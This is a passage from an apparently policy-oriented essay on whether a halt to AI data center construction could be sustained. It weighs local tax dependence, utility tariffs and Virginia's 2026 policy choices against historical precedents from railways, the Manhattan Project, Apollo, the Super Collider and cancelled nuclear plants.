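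Data centers create few permanent jobs. In 2024, the Virginia legislature's auditors found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, half of them contractors. At that ratio, the 43 million square feet in Loudoun in 2025 would support about 8,600 jobs. Meta promised at least 500 permanent jobs at Hyperion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, a 2 GW campus would cost $82 billion, or about $160 million per job if it employed 500 people. Hyundai's $7.6 billion car factory near Savannah, Georgia, is supposed to employ about 8,500 people, or about $0.9 million per job. An American nuclear power plant usually employs 500 to 800 people.

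These numbers suggest that a data center has fewer local defenders than a factory or a reactor. Thousands of people lose their wages when a factory closes, and they know why, while most residents near a closed data center lose a tax cut they may never have connected with it.

### Power plants built for one customer

A utility pays for a new power plant or power line over several decades by charging its customers, and regulators decide how to divide the cost among them. If the utility built a plant for one data center and the data center's owner leaves, regulators may let the utility charge its other customers, including households, for the remaining cost.

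Entergy's gas plants for Hyperion show how large the bill could be. If Entergy spread their $3.2 billion cost evenly over 30 years, half of it would remain when the 15-year contract ended:

$3.2 billion × 15/30 = $1.6 billion

$1.6 billion ÷ 1.1 million customers = about $1,450 each

Those are all of Entergy's customers in Louisiana. The sum leaves out interest and Entergy's profit, but it could still be too high because the plants would still produce electricity that other customers might need.

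Many regulators now require minimum payments from large customers. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved such a tariff for the utility Dominion Energy in November 2025. From 2027, a new customer that wants more than 25 MW must sign a 14-year contract and pay for at least 85 percent of the power line capacity it reserves and 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if it uses none. If a law shut down a 200 MW campus, its owner would still have to pay for 170 MW of line capacity and 120 MW of generation. Ohio's regulators approved a similar rule for AEP Ohio earlier that year.

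Such tariffs protect households when a single customer changes its plans, but they offer less protection against a national ban. The tariffs leave part of the generating cost uncovered, and the contracts can expire before the plants are paid for. A developer without other income might also go bankrupt and stop paying. Utilities can ask for collateral, but under a ban many developers might fail in the same year.

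How much households would lose also depends on whether anyone else wants the power. Loudoun's electricity use has risen by 240 percent in five years, CBS News reports. The developer Vantage has been running gas turbines around the clock at its Sterling campus because Dominion told it that grid power would not be available until 2040. With so many customers waiting, Dominion could easily find another use for capacity that one data center gave up. Entergy would find that much harder in rural Louisiana. A ban on using data centers for AI would reduce the number of customers waiting everywhere, so even Dominion might have power to spare.

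### What states give up

Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, so the state bears much of the cost of attracting data centers while counties collect most of the revenue. In Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6 percent, the exemption on the standard campus is worth:

$5.6 billion × 0.06 = $336 million

The same campus would pay Loudoun about $450 million in its first five years, but each time all its chips were replaced, the state and region would forgo tax on the new ones. Statewide, the exemption cost about $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, although officials originally expected about $1.5 million a year. Those figures come from a party committee's call for repeal, the Loudoun Democrats' *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. The state Senate's repeal plan used a similar estimate of $1.9 billion in state and local revenue.

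The state would not have collected the full $1.6 billion without the exemption, because some data centers would have gone elsewhere. In 2019 the legislature's auditors estimated that without it, companies would have made 90 percent of the investment outside Virginia. If that is still true of new sites, repealing the exemption would raise little from them. But owners can't move existing buildings, so most would probably pay the tax on replacement chips, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts.

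In 2026 Virginia's legislators kept the exemption but began taxing the electricity data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*). They expect the tax to raise up to $600 million a year. The standard campus would pay about $20 million, which is too little to make an owner abandon an $8.2 billion investment. Prince William County, next to Loudoun, also raised its tax on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

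According to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, Rizer argues that Virginia should keep its promise to an industry that has invested more than $200 billion there. The Loudoun Chamber, which represents local businesses, warns that changing the rules for one industry would discourage others from investing. Their concern is future investment, so it is weaker if a county no longer wants more data centers.

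The electricity tax could also make the whole state more dependent. Some of the money will help pay for public transit in Arlington and Alexandria and cover budget shortfalls in Fairfax. Legislators from places with few data centers now have a reason to want the existing ones to keep running.

### Do hosts defend the data centers they depend on?

In 2026, officials in Northern Virginia defended existing data centers and resisted new ones. Loudoun County's supervisors had voted 7–2 in March 2025 to end automatic approval of new sites (McGuireWoods, *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*). In July 2026 they voted 6–1 to study a pause on all applications. Supervisor Juli Briskman, who proposed the study, told States Newsroom that residents had been "begging us to do something". In October, Amazon dropped a project in Ashburn that residents and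 elected officials had fought (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

The supervisors approved the pause on November 17. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gives its length as 10 months, but *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Commercial Observer, 2026) gives it as 12. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (Venable, 2026) reports that the county attorney had warned in July that Virginia law allows such pauses only in narrow circumstances. A developer might therefore challenge the pause in court.

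Prince William County also depends on data centers. Its proposed 2027 budget included $549.7 million from them, about 28 percent of general fund tax revenue (Potomac Local News, 2026). Its supervisors still voted unanimously in September to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). They also voted 8–0 against a campus of 43 million square feet, as much data center space as Loudoun had in 2025, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*.

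Loudoun's supervisors were more careful with projects that already had permission. They had exempted 23 unbuilt data centers from the stricter rules of 2025. In September 2026, Briskman and a colleague wanted to remove that exemption, but the board put off the vote because it feared lawsuits (FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*). The developers' legal rights seem to have protected these projects more than the county's need for revenue did.

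The supervisors also helped a data center that was already running. Less than two weeks before the pause, they voted 6–3 for a new substation in Sterling. In return, Dominion agreed to supply power to the Vantage campus in about two years instead of in 2040, and the campus's gas turbines will then come down (All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026)). The agreement should reduce the turbine noise and emissions that neighbors had complained about, and let the campus keep operating and paying taxes.

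These votes are limited evidence that Loudoun's supervisors would support a national pause. The county could stop taking applications without losing much revenue in the short term, because owners could still replace equipment and the 23 exempt projects could still add to the tax base. A national ban that covered upgrades would cut the county's revenue within a year, so the supervisors might well oppose it.

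Stafford's supervisors, who are still waiting for most of their revenue, continued to process 11 applications. But officials there said the law did not allow a moratorium (Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026)), so it is unclear whether the supervisors would have wanted one. Elsewhere, a Prince William supervisor asked the state for clear authority to delay decisions on large projects, and Spotsylvania County asked it for a statewide moratorium (Kiser's *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (2026)).

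The groups most likely to defend existing data centers are those that would notice the loss of tax revenue. In Loudoun these include teachers, parents and county employees. Officials can create more such groups by promising data center revenue to a particular purpose. Henrico County, near Richmond, did this with a housing fund that aims to make 750 homes available in five years. When the Royal Examiner described the fund, it had approved 472 homes and completed deals on 85. A family waiting for one of those homes has a more obvious reason to care about data center revenue than a homeowner whose tax rate is a few cents lower.

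## What became of the railways, the Manhattan Project and Apollo after the money was spent?

Railway companies kept their trains running after the crashes of the 1840s and 1870s, although many investors in the new lines lost heavily. The Manhattan Project had achieved its purpose by August 1945, but the government kept its main sites and later expanded the work. Apollo's spending, by contrast, fell from 1966 on, and NASA cancelled the last planned landings even though the rockets were already built. The amount already spent had little to do with these outcomes. The railways survived because they could cover their running costs, and the bomb factories survived because the Cold War gave the government a new reason to run them.

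The table compares these projects with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993, when it was about one-fifth complete.

| Project | Who had paid | Who would lose from stopping | Attempt to stop or cut it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Mostly shareholders | Shareholders, builders, towns still waiting for a line | Investors stopped funding new lines | Building nearly ceased, but trains kept running |
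| American railroads, 1870s | Mostly bondholders | Bondholders, builders, towns that had paid subsidies | Lenders refused more credit | Bankruptcies, new owners, and more building from 1879 |
| Manhattan Project | Taxpayers | Officials, contractors, 120,000 workers | A congressman threatened an investigation | Cuts after the war, then a huge expansion |
| Apollo | Taxpayers | Contractors, about 430,000 workers | Presidents and Congress cut the budget | No landings after 1972 |
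| Super Collider | Taxpayers, including those of Texas | Physicists, contractors, 2,000 workers | The House voted to end it | Abandoned |

### Why the trains kept running

Between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, the best-known index of British railway shares fell by 64 percent. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) blames new lines that cost more and earned less than their promoters had promised. Investors expected to pay about £20,000 a mile and collect at least £2,000 a mile in yearly revenue. The actual cost was 50 to 100 percent higher, and the new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile.

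One of the worst investments was the East Anglian Railway. Its promoters told Parliament that they would build 87 miles for £764,400 and make a profit of £58,506 a year. They had built only 68 miles by the end of 1848, for £1,247,382, and in 1855 those miles still brought in just £46,694. If running costs took half of that revenue, the returns were:

Promised: £58,506 ÷ £764,400 = 7.7 percent

Actual: £23,347 ÷ £1,247,382 = 1.9 percent

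An investor who had known this in 1845 would not have invested. Once the line existed, however, closing it would have meant giving up about £23,000 a year, and the used embankments would have sold for little. So the line stayed open, and in 1862 it became part of the much larger Great Eastern Railway.

Companies also kept building for several years after share prices began to fall. Britain had 2,536 miles of railway in 1845 and 6,890 in 1851, partly because investors had already committed to the spending. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) explains that a shareholder usually paid a deposit of about a tenth and signed a contract to pay the rest whenever the company asked for it. He still owed the money if the share price fell. By the early 1850s, new investment had almost stopped, though the major companies still paid dividends, at a lower rate than before.

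The American crash of 1873 began with Jay Cooke's efforts to finance the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. According to Ahamed, Cooke had promised to raise $100 million but raised only $14 million, so he lent the railroad money that his bank's depositors could withdraw at any time. He persisted, in what looks like escalation of commitment, until September 18, 1873, when the large New York banks refused to lend him any more and his bank closed. Within two years, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

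Builders laid 7,500 miles of track in 1872 and only 1,600 in 1875, according to Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873*. Financial History (2023) dates the next appreciable expansion to 1879. Hardly anyone tore up the main lines in the meantime. Courts sold bankrupt railroads or put them under receivers, managers who ran them for the creditors. For example, a judge ordered the Toledo, Wabash & Western sold to pay its debts, according to Strecker's *Multiple Railroads Go Bankrupt*. It became the Wabash Railroad and later part of Norfolk Southern, which still runs trains today. The Northern Pacific also went bankrupt, and its new owners completed the line in 1883.

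The pattern repeated after the panic of 1893, when railroads with 24 percent of the country's mileage were in receivership, according to the business weekly *Bradstreet's*. Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908) studies the court takeovers and foreclosure sales of those years. Bankruptcy makes a poor investment easier to keep running because the new owner pays a low price and starts without most of the old debt, so a line that could never have repaid its builders may be profitable for the new owner.

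The same would probably happen to many data centers if AI companies ran out of money, although the buyers would get less value because chips age much faster than track. But anyone with a copy of a trained model could still use it, and engineers would remember how to build the next one. A financial crash might therefore delay AI by some years without undoing the technology. Ahamed estimates that the 1873 crash delayed the American railroad network by about half a decade.

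Both railway crashes show that building can stop abruptly when lenders lose confidence, however much companies have already spent. They don't show what would happen if a government tried to stop a technology, because no government tried to in either case.

### How railway owners and towns used their influence

People who had already invested in British railways often opposed building more. Ordinary shareholders feared that new lines would lower their profits. By 1860, Odlyzko writes, everybody wanted railways but nobody wanted to invest in them. Towns without a station feared being left behind, and a railway newspaper took their side, writing that "the district without a railway is in these days a district behind the age."

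The towns mostly won. Promoters would get Parliament's permission for a line linking two rival companies, then offer it to both, and each company would bid to keep the traffic from the other. The chairman of the Great Western later complained that his company had bought off too many opponents in this way. New kinds of debt helped the network grow from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to 15,000 in 1870, at a cost of £170 million, or nearly 20 percent of a year's GDP. Railway shares crashed again in 1866 and 1867. A letter writer had argued in The Times that even a railway that ruined its investors benefited the nation.

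Parliament had its own reason to keep lines open. It had given the companies power to force landowners to sell, and could justify this only if the public got a working railway in return. Personal interest also played a part, since many members of Parliament held shares in the railways they voted to approve, according to *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*, a wiki article.

Many American towns borrowed money to attract a railroad, and some later regretted it. Dubuque, Iowa, contested its railroad bonds, but the Supreme Court ruled for the bondholders in 1864. Farmers and merchants who depended on a single line also resented its prices. Illinois and several nearby states passed laws in the 1870s to limit what railroads could charge, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877. In 1887 Congress created a federal commission to regulate railroads.

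These customers wanted the trains to keep running and to charge less. Their dependence protected the service but not the owners' profits, much as Vernon's obsolescing bargain would predict. From 1920, railroads needed the commission's permission to abandon a line, and towns could object. A county that relies on data centers has a similar interest in keeping them open while taxing them more heavily. The British record also supports the idea that owners of finished data centers might tolerate a halt to new construction, although the British shareholders who wanted a halt did not get one.

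### Did the cost of the atomic bomb push officials to use it?

The Manhattan Project cost $1.9 billion through the end of 1945. Nearly three-quarters of that was spent on plant (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had first estimated $400 million for the whole project. Only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*).

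By early 1945 the Manhattan Project was hard to keep secret. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) told Henry Stimson that the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and that members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the army, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of the money spent on land, housing and roads.

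James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, was also worried. In a memorandum that March, quoted by South Asia Citizens Wire, he warned President Roosevelt that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. According to *Hiroshima AND Nagasaki*, he also asked how anyone could get Congress to pay for atomic research after the war without showing results for the money already spent. Stimson, in *Why We Used Atomic Bomb*, recalled that one distinguished official feared the project was "a lemon".

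Some writers conclude from such evidence that the $2 billion helped cause the bombing of Hiroshima. The political scientist Leon Sigal made the most careful case for this in *Fighting to a Finish* (1988). He argued that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to justify its cost and avoided giving President Truman alternatives that might have upset Groves's plans. The project had begun as a race against Germany, and Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* describes how Japan became the target as the danger of a German bomb faded.

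Most historians think the cost was at most a secondary motive for using the bomb. Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a 1990 review of the scholarship, found Sigal's account useful but objected that it did not show why Truman and his senior advisers did not overrule Groves. The prevailing view in the scholarship he reviewed was that officials had always assumed they would use the bomb, mainly to end the war and partly for its effect on the Soviet Union. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, accepts that Groves cared about having to account for the money, but doubts it was his main motive and thinks it does not explain Stimson's or Truman's choices.

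In *J. Samuel Walker's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), Walker thinks Truman had a much simpler reason for using the atomic bomb, which was that it might shorten the war and save American lives. He points out that about 3,000 American soldiers and Marines died in July 1945, a month without a major land battle. He thinks Truman would have used the bomb to save even far fewer lives than that.

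Truman's history makes the sunk cost fallacy an even less likely explanation. He had not started the project, had tried to audit it as a senator, and became president only in April 1945, yet he hardly hesitated to use the bomb. Byrnes's memorandum does not fit the fallacy well either, because in it he recommended an independent scientific review of whether to continue. The spending made officials fear an inquiry, but there is only weak evidence that this fear changed the decision.

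### How a wartime project became permanent

When Japan surrendered, the government owned factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. If large sunk sums protected a project, the most expensive sites should have done best. The record is different:

| Site | Cost through 1945 | What happened afterwards |
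|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | $512 million | Enriched uranium until the 1960s |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | $478 million | Stopped nearly all enrichment by the end of 1946, and later made weapon parts |
| Hanford | $390 million | Grew from three reactors to nine, the last of which closed in 1987 |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | Still designs nuclear weapons |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | $16 million | Closed in September 1945 |

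The Y-12 plant took a quarter of the Manhattan Project's money, but the government stopped enriching uranium there within 18 months of Japan's surrender because the K-25 plant could do it more cheaply. Los Alamos took 4 percent, and its laboratory now employs more than 10,000 people. The government could replace one enrichment method with another, but it needed the skills of the Los Alamos scientists for every new weapon.

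Local jobs did not count for much at first, and there was little sign of a lobby strong enough to keep the Manhattan Project going without a purpose. Oak Ridge's population fell from about 75,000 in 1945 to 30,000 in 1950. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the agency that took over the project, describes a laboratory there with an obsolete reactor and crumbling temporary buildings, where some scientists were talking of resigning.

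The great expansion of bomb production followed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the start of the Korean War in 1950. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and more than 18,000 by 1960. To make them, the government enlarged Hanford and Oak Ridge, but it also built huge plants in South Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio, where it had no wartime factories to protect. This suggests the Cold War was the main cause. But the wartime plants gave officials working reactors and trained staff to begin with, so each additional bomb cost less than it would have in a country starting from nothing.

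Host towns gained influence later. President Johnson announced cuts in plutonium production in 1964, and by 1971 the government had closed eight of Hanford's nine reactors. Local leaders could not prevent this, so they worked with their senators to attract other employers. The ninth reactor, which also supplied steam to generate electricity, stayed open longer. Today thousands of people work at Hanford cleaning up the radioactive waste.

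The Manhattan Project had one owner and no paying customers, so as a business it has almost nothing in common with AI. It is a closer precedent for an AI program that a government considers essential to its defense. Its history suggests that military rivalry could keep such a program going even if private investors had lost interest, regardless of how much the government had already spent on data centers.

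### Apollo and its cancelled landings

Apollo had the features that are supposed to protect a project politically. It had large contractors and employed people in many states, and the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA's administrator, James Webb, also built what American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* calls "a seamless web of political liaisons".

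Some counties depended more heavily on NASA for jobs than Loudoun County does on data centers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Thanks JFK States Gained from Space Program* (2013) reports that in the late 1960s NASA accounted for 22 percent of the jobs in Brevard County, Florida, where the rockets were launched, and 57 percent in Hancock County, Mississippi, where engineers tested the engines.

NASA's funding began to shrink before anyone reached the Moon. Its appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965, according to NASA's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. President Johnson was also paying for new social programs and the Vietnam War. By fiscal year 1971, NASA's budget had fallen to $3.3 billion, and Apollo's share had dropped by almost half in a single year, to less than $1 billion, according to *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site.

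NASA cancelled Apollo 20 early in 1970 and Apollo 18 and 19 that September, after a further $50 million cut to the program. The cut was about 0.2 percent of Apollo's total cost, which The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts at $25.8 billion. NASA had bought 15 Saturn V rockets and flew 13, the last of them to launch the Skylab space station in 1973. Parts of the unused rockets are now in museums.

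The decision to cancel the last Apollo missions was defensible on future spending, risks and benefits alone, though someone who hated to waste money already spent would surely have flown them. Each flight needed a large staff and put three lives at risk, and the explosion on Apollo 13 in April 1970 had shown how real that risk was. The United States had already won the race to the Moon, so another landing would add to scientific knowledge but little to national prestige.

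Employment fell even faster than the budget. At the peak, about 433,000 people worked for NASA, its contractors and universities on its projects, according to NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. The total fell to 243,000 by 1969 and 126,000 by 1974. The cuts started well before the first landing. *American Space Programme Diminishes*, an April 1968 press report in Papers Past, reported that the company that made the Saturn engines had cut its workforce from 20,000 to 11,500 in four years and closed a California plant.

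This timing helps to explain why so many jobs did so little to protect the program. Most of the work was designing and building the machines for the first time, so many workers had already left when NASA cancelled the last landings. Most of those who remained worked for contractors. *Moonport* explains that NASA had hired contractors partly to avoid having too many permanent government employees when the program ended. According to Florida Memory's *Florida and the Apollo Program*, the state's space workforce peaked at 25,600 in September 1968, and soon after the first landing NASA announced that another 5,000 jobs would go by the end of the year. Data center jobs follow a similar pattern.

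Apollo's institutions lasted much longer than the Moon landings. NASA closed a research center in Massachusetts in 1970 but kept its large centers in Florida, Texas, Alabama and Mississippi. President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. The historian John Logsdon found in *After Apollo?* (2015) that Nixon considered, among other things, aerospace jobs in states important to his reelection. The Shuttle used Apollo's launch pads and assembly building in Florida, and NASA tested its engines in Hancock County, Mississippi. The host regions had failed to save the Moon landings, but they and the contractors helped win the smaller Shuttle program.

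That protection has limits. One in five NASA employees left in 2025. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts the remaining civil service staff at about 14,000, the fewest since before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in 1961.

Apollo is weak evidence about private AI companies because it earned no revenue. Moon rockets had no other customer once Congress declined to pay for them, whereas Microsoft's customers would complain if its data centers closed. Apollo is a better comparison for the companies that build and supply data centers. Its contractors were numerous and well connected, but they still lost sales once their customer wanted fewer machines.

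### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to send particles around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas, and smash them together at higher energies than any earlier machine. When Congress cancelled it in October 1993, the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion, and crews had dug 14 miles of tunnel.

The Super Collider had powerful supporters. The Cato Institute's *Super Boondoggle* (1992), from a think tank that favors small government, complained of "a tremendous amount of special interest support" and furious lobbying by the White House. But President George H. W. Bush, a Texan, lost the 1992 election, and the House voted against the collider by 280 to 150 in June 1993 and by 282 to 143 in October. President Clinton reluctantly signed the bill that ended the project, and Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project*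 (1993) reported that $640 million meant for the collider would pay for dismantling it.

The $2 billion was a poor argument for continuing because the remaining cost had grown faster than the work. Officials had first described a machine costing a little over $4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was close to $11 billion, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics:

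$11 billion − $2 billion = $9 billion

After years of work, finishing the collider would still have cost about twice the original estimate for the whole machine. A legislator who thought it was worth $7 billion could sensibly have voted to begin it and later to stop it. Many of the votes against it came from newly elected House members, who had no part in the original decision. Of the 113 who voted, 81 opposed it, many after campaigning to cut government spending.

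The space station had many of the same problems as the collider, but it survived in the House by a single vote in the same week of June 1993 that the House voted against the collider, as AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reported. AIP's review notes that the station supported far more jobs, in far more places. This is some of the best evidence that the spread of jobs protects a project better than the money already spent on it. But the station also had foreign partners, while critics of the collider complained repeatedly that other countries were contributing too little, so jobs may not have been the only reason for the different outcomes.

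About 2,000 people were still working on the collider when the project ended. Farrar, a local supporter, told the Texas television station KIII that he had feared Waxahachie "would just fold up". But the town is within reach of Dallas, and its population more than doubled between 1990 and 2020. A chemical company later bought the collider's main site. A remote town would have found it harder to recover, as Richland Parish might if Meta abandoned Hyperion.

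Some physicists in other fields had opposed the collider because they hoped to get its money. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* notes that they did not get it, and that the Large Hadron Collider in Europe benefited most from the cancellation. American particle physicists joined that project, which found the Higgs boson in 2012. Stopping the American collider therefore moved part of the work to Europe, and AI development could move in the same way if only one country paused it.

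The collider is a good precedent for a half-built data center whose costs have run out of control, but a poor one for the AI industry as a whole. A particle accelerator that is one-fifth built cannot do any physics, whereas finished AI campuses can already serve customers even though the wider buildout is far from complete. If construction stopped, their owners would still have working assets and income they could use to defend them, which the physicists in Texas never had.

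## Why did nuclear construction stop after so much had been spent?

American utilities stopped building nuclear plants mainly because demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become very expensive. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, on which they had spent about $10 billion. Most of these were still only plans, and utilities finished most of the plants whose construction was well advanced. But New York State negotiated the closure of one finished plant before it had sold any electricity, and Austrian voters rejected another.

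Nuclear power is the closest precedent for AI data centers. Private companies built most of the American plants, largely with borrowed money, and sold the power to customers. Host towns depended on the property taxes, and many people feared accidents. Unlike AI companies, the utilities were regulated monopolies. Their customers could not easily switch suppliers, so regulators could make those customers pay for plants that never ran.

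### A hundred cancelled reactors

Utilities ordered 251 reactors between 1953 and 1978. The federal government's energy statisticians counted what became of them in the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983):

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
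| Total | 251 | 100 |

Builders had started work on only 18 of the 100, and the most advanced was 27 percent complete. The average loss was therefore about $100 million, but the losses were very uneven. Six reactors that publicly owned utilities were building accounted for $4.2 billion of the total.

The agency was too optimistic in expecting utilities to finish nearly all the reactors that were more than 20 percent complete. The trade magazine POWER (2018) lists what utilities had spent on projects they abandoned later in the 1980s: $1.6 billion at Zimmer in Ohio, $2.5 billion at Marble Hill in Indiana, $4 billion at Midland in Michigan, $6 billion at Bellefonte in Alabama and $800 million on a second reactor at Seabrook in New Hampshire. These five projects cost $14.9 billion in total, one and a half times as much as the first 100 cancellations. Zimmer was 97 percent complete when its owners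 decided to turn it into a coal plant.

Utilities did finish many other plants. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, 47 reactors, all approved before 1977, came into service in the late 1970s and the 1980s, more than doubling the country's nuclear capacity. Capacity therefore kept growing for a decade after utilities stopped ordering reactors. AI capacity would also keep growing for a while if a law barred new data centers but exempted those under construction.

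### Why the utilities stopped

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for each cancellation from the utilities or from regulators' decisions. Many reactors had more than one:

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

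Utilities had a motive to blame events beyond their control, because regulators let them recover only money they had spent prudently. But independent evidence supports the first two reasons. Until 1972, forecasters expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year. The oil embargo of 1973 raised prices and slowed the economy, and growth in electricity use fell to around 3 percent. Over ten years the difference is enormous:

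At 7 percent a year: 1.07¹⁰ = 1.97

At 3 percent a year: 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34

A utility with 10 gigawatts of plants would need another 9.7 gigawatts in the first case and only 3.4 in the second. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows how much spare capacity resulted. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers need when demand peaks, but they had 35 percent more in 1975 and between 30 and 41 percent more in every year through 1984.

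Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 15 percent for an unfinished plant, each year of delay costs it another $150 million in interest. Selling shares was no easier, since most utilities' shares traded well below book value and issuing more would have reduced earnings per share.

Construction costs were also rising fast before any major accident. Koomey and Hultman note that utilities began building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. By 1982, government analysts expected new nuclear plants to have a significant cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

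In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Federal regulators issued no operating licenses for ten months and began requiring evacuation plans. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* argues that governments nearly regulated the industry out of existence. That is partly fair for plants under construction in 1979, whose owners had to change their designs while paying interest. But utilities had cancelled 52 reactors by the end of 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident.

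A few states stopped plants directly. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the waste problem was solved, but it exempted plants already under construction, whose owners had the most to lose. The law helped end the Sundesert and Stanislaus projects, where construction had not started.

The Energy Information Administration also concluded that many of the cancelled plants would have benefited customers, mainly by replacing expensive oil and gas. If so, some utilities gave up plants that were worth finishing, because they could not raise the money. A large quasi-rent gives an owner a reason to continue, but the owner still needs cash to pay the builders. An AI developer with a half-finished campus could have the same problem if its lenders withdrew.

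### How regulators made stopping easier

Traditionally, state commissions let a private utility charge customers for the cost of a finished plant plus a profit on the money invested. This can encourage the utility to finish a plant that is worth less than the cost of completing it. Suppose a utility has spent $1 billion and needs another $1 billion to finish, but the plant would be worth only $600 million because demand has fallen. Stopping would save society $400 million. But if customers must pay for finished plants and not for abandoned ones, the utility loses $1 billion by stopping and nothing by continuing.

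Most commissions reduced this problem by sharing out the loss. Of 21 cancelled projects with large losses that regulators had ruled on by 1983, 16 received partial recovery from at least one commission. Typically the utility could charge customers for the money it had spent, in installments over about ten years, but could earn no profit on the part still unpaid. It also deducted the loss from its taxable income, which moved part of the cost to taxpayers. The Energy Information Administration estimated who would bear the loss on a typical plant:

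| Years over which customers repay | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 percent | 65 percent | 22 percent |
| 5 | 19 percent | 49 percent | 32 percent |
| 10 | 28 percent | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| 20 | 38 percent | 6 percent | 56 percent |

With ten years of installments, the utility in the example loses about $280 million by stopping. It might still prefer to finish, unless it could not borrow the second billion or feared that regulators would not let it charge customers the full cost. By the early 1980s, utilities faced both risks.

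States differed in how much of the cost they let companies recover. New York allowed full recovery, while Oregon allowed none because its voters had banned charges for property that was not serving customers. Regulators in North Carolina, Oklahoma and Massachusetts gave three companies better terms than usual because they feared the companies would otherwise be too weak to provide electricity. The agency observed that customers and taxpayers paid most of the cost, though they had little or no control over the decision to build.

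The same thing happened in South Carolina in 2017, when utilities abandoned two half-built reactors after spending about $9 billion. Michigan Public (2017) blamed flat demand, cheap natural gas, overruns and the bankruptcy of the builder, Westinghouse. A 2007 state law allowed the private utility to charge customers for the plant even if it was abandoned. Georgia was also building two Westinghouse reactors of the same design, but it had federal loan guarantees and regulators who agreed to continue, and it finished both by 2024.

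AI companies have no captive customers who can be made to pay for an abandoned data center. Writing one off would also save them less tax, because the federal corporate tax rate is now 21 percent, down from 46 percent in 1983. Their shareholders would therefore bear more of the loss than utility investors did, which gives the companies a stronger reason to resist a halt to construction.

### The Washington default

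The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a consortium of public utilities, tried to build five reactors at once. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, backed the bonds for the first three. For Projects 4 and 5, the consortium needed promises from local utilities, and many of them hesitated. Financial History recounts that in June 1976 Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, warned them that by mid-1983 the agency might be unable to meet their needs if they did not take part. Martorelli (2022) reports that 88 utilities signed.

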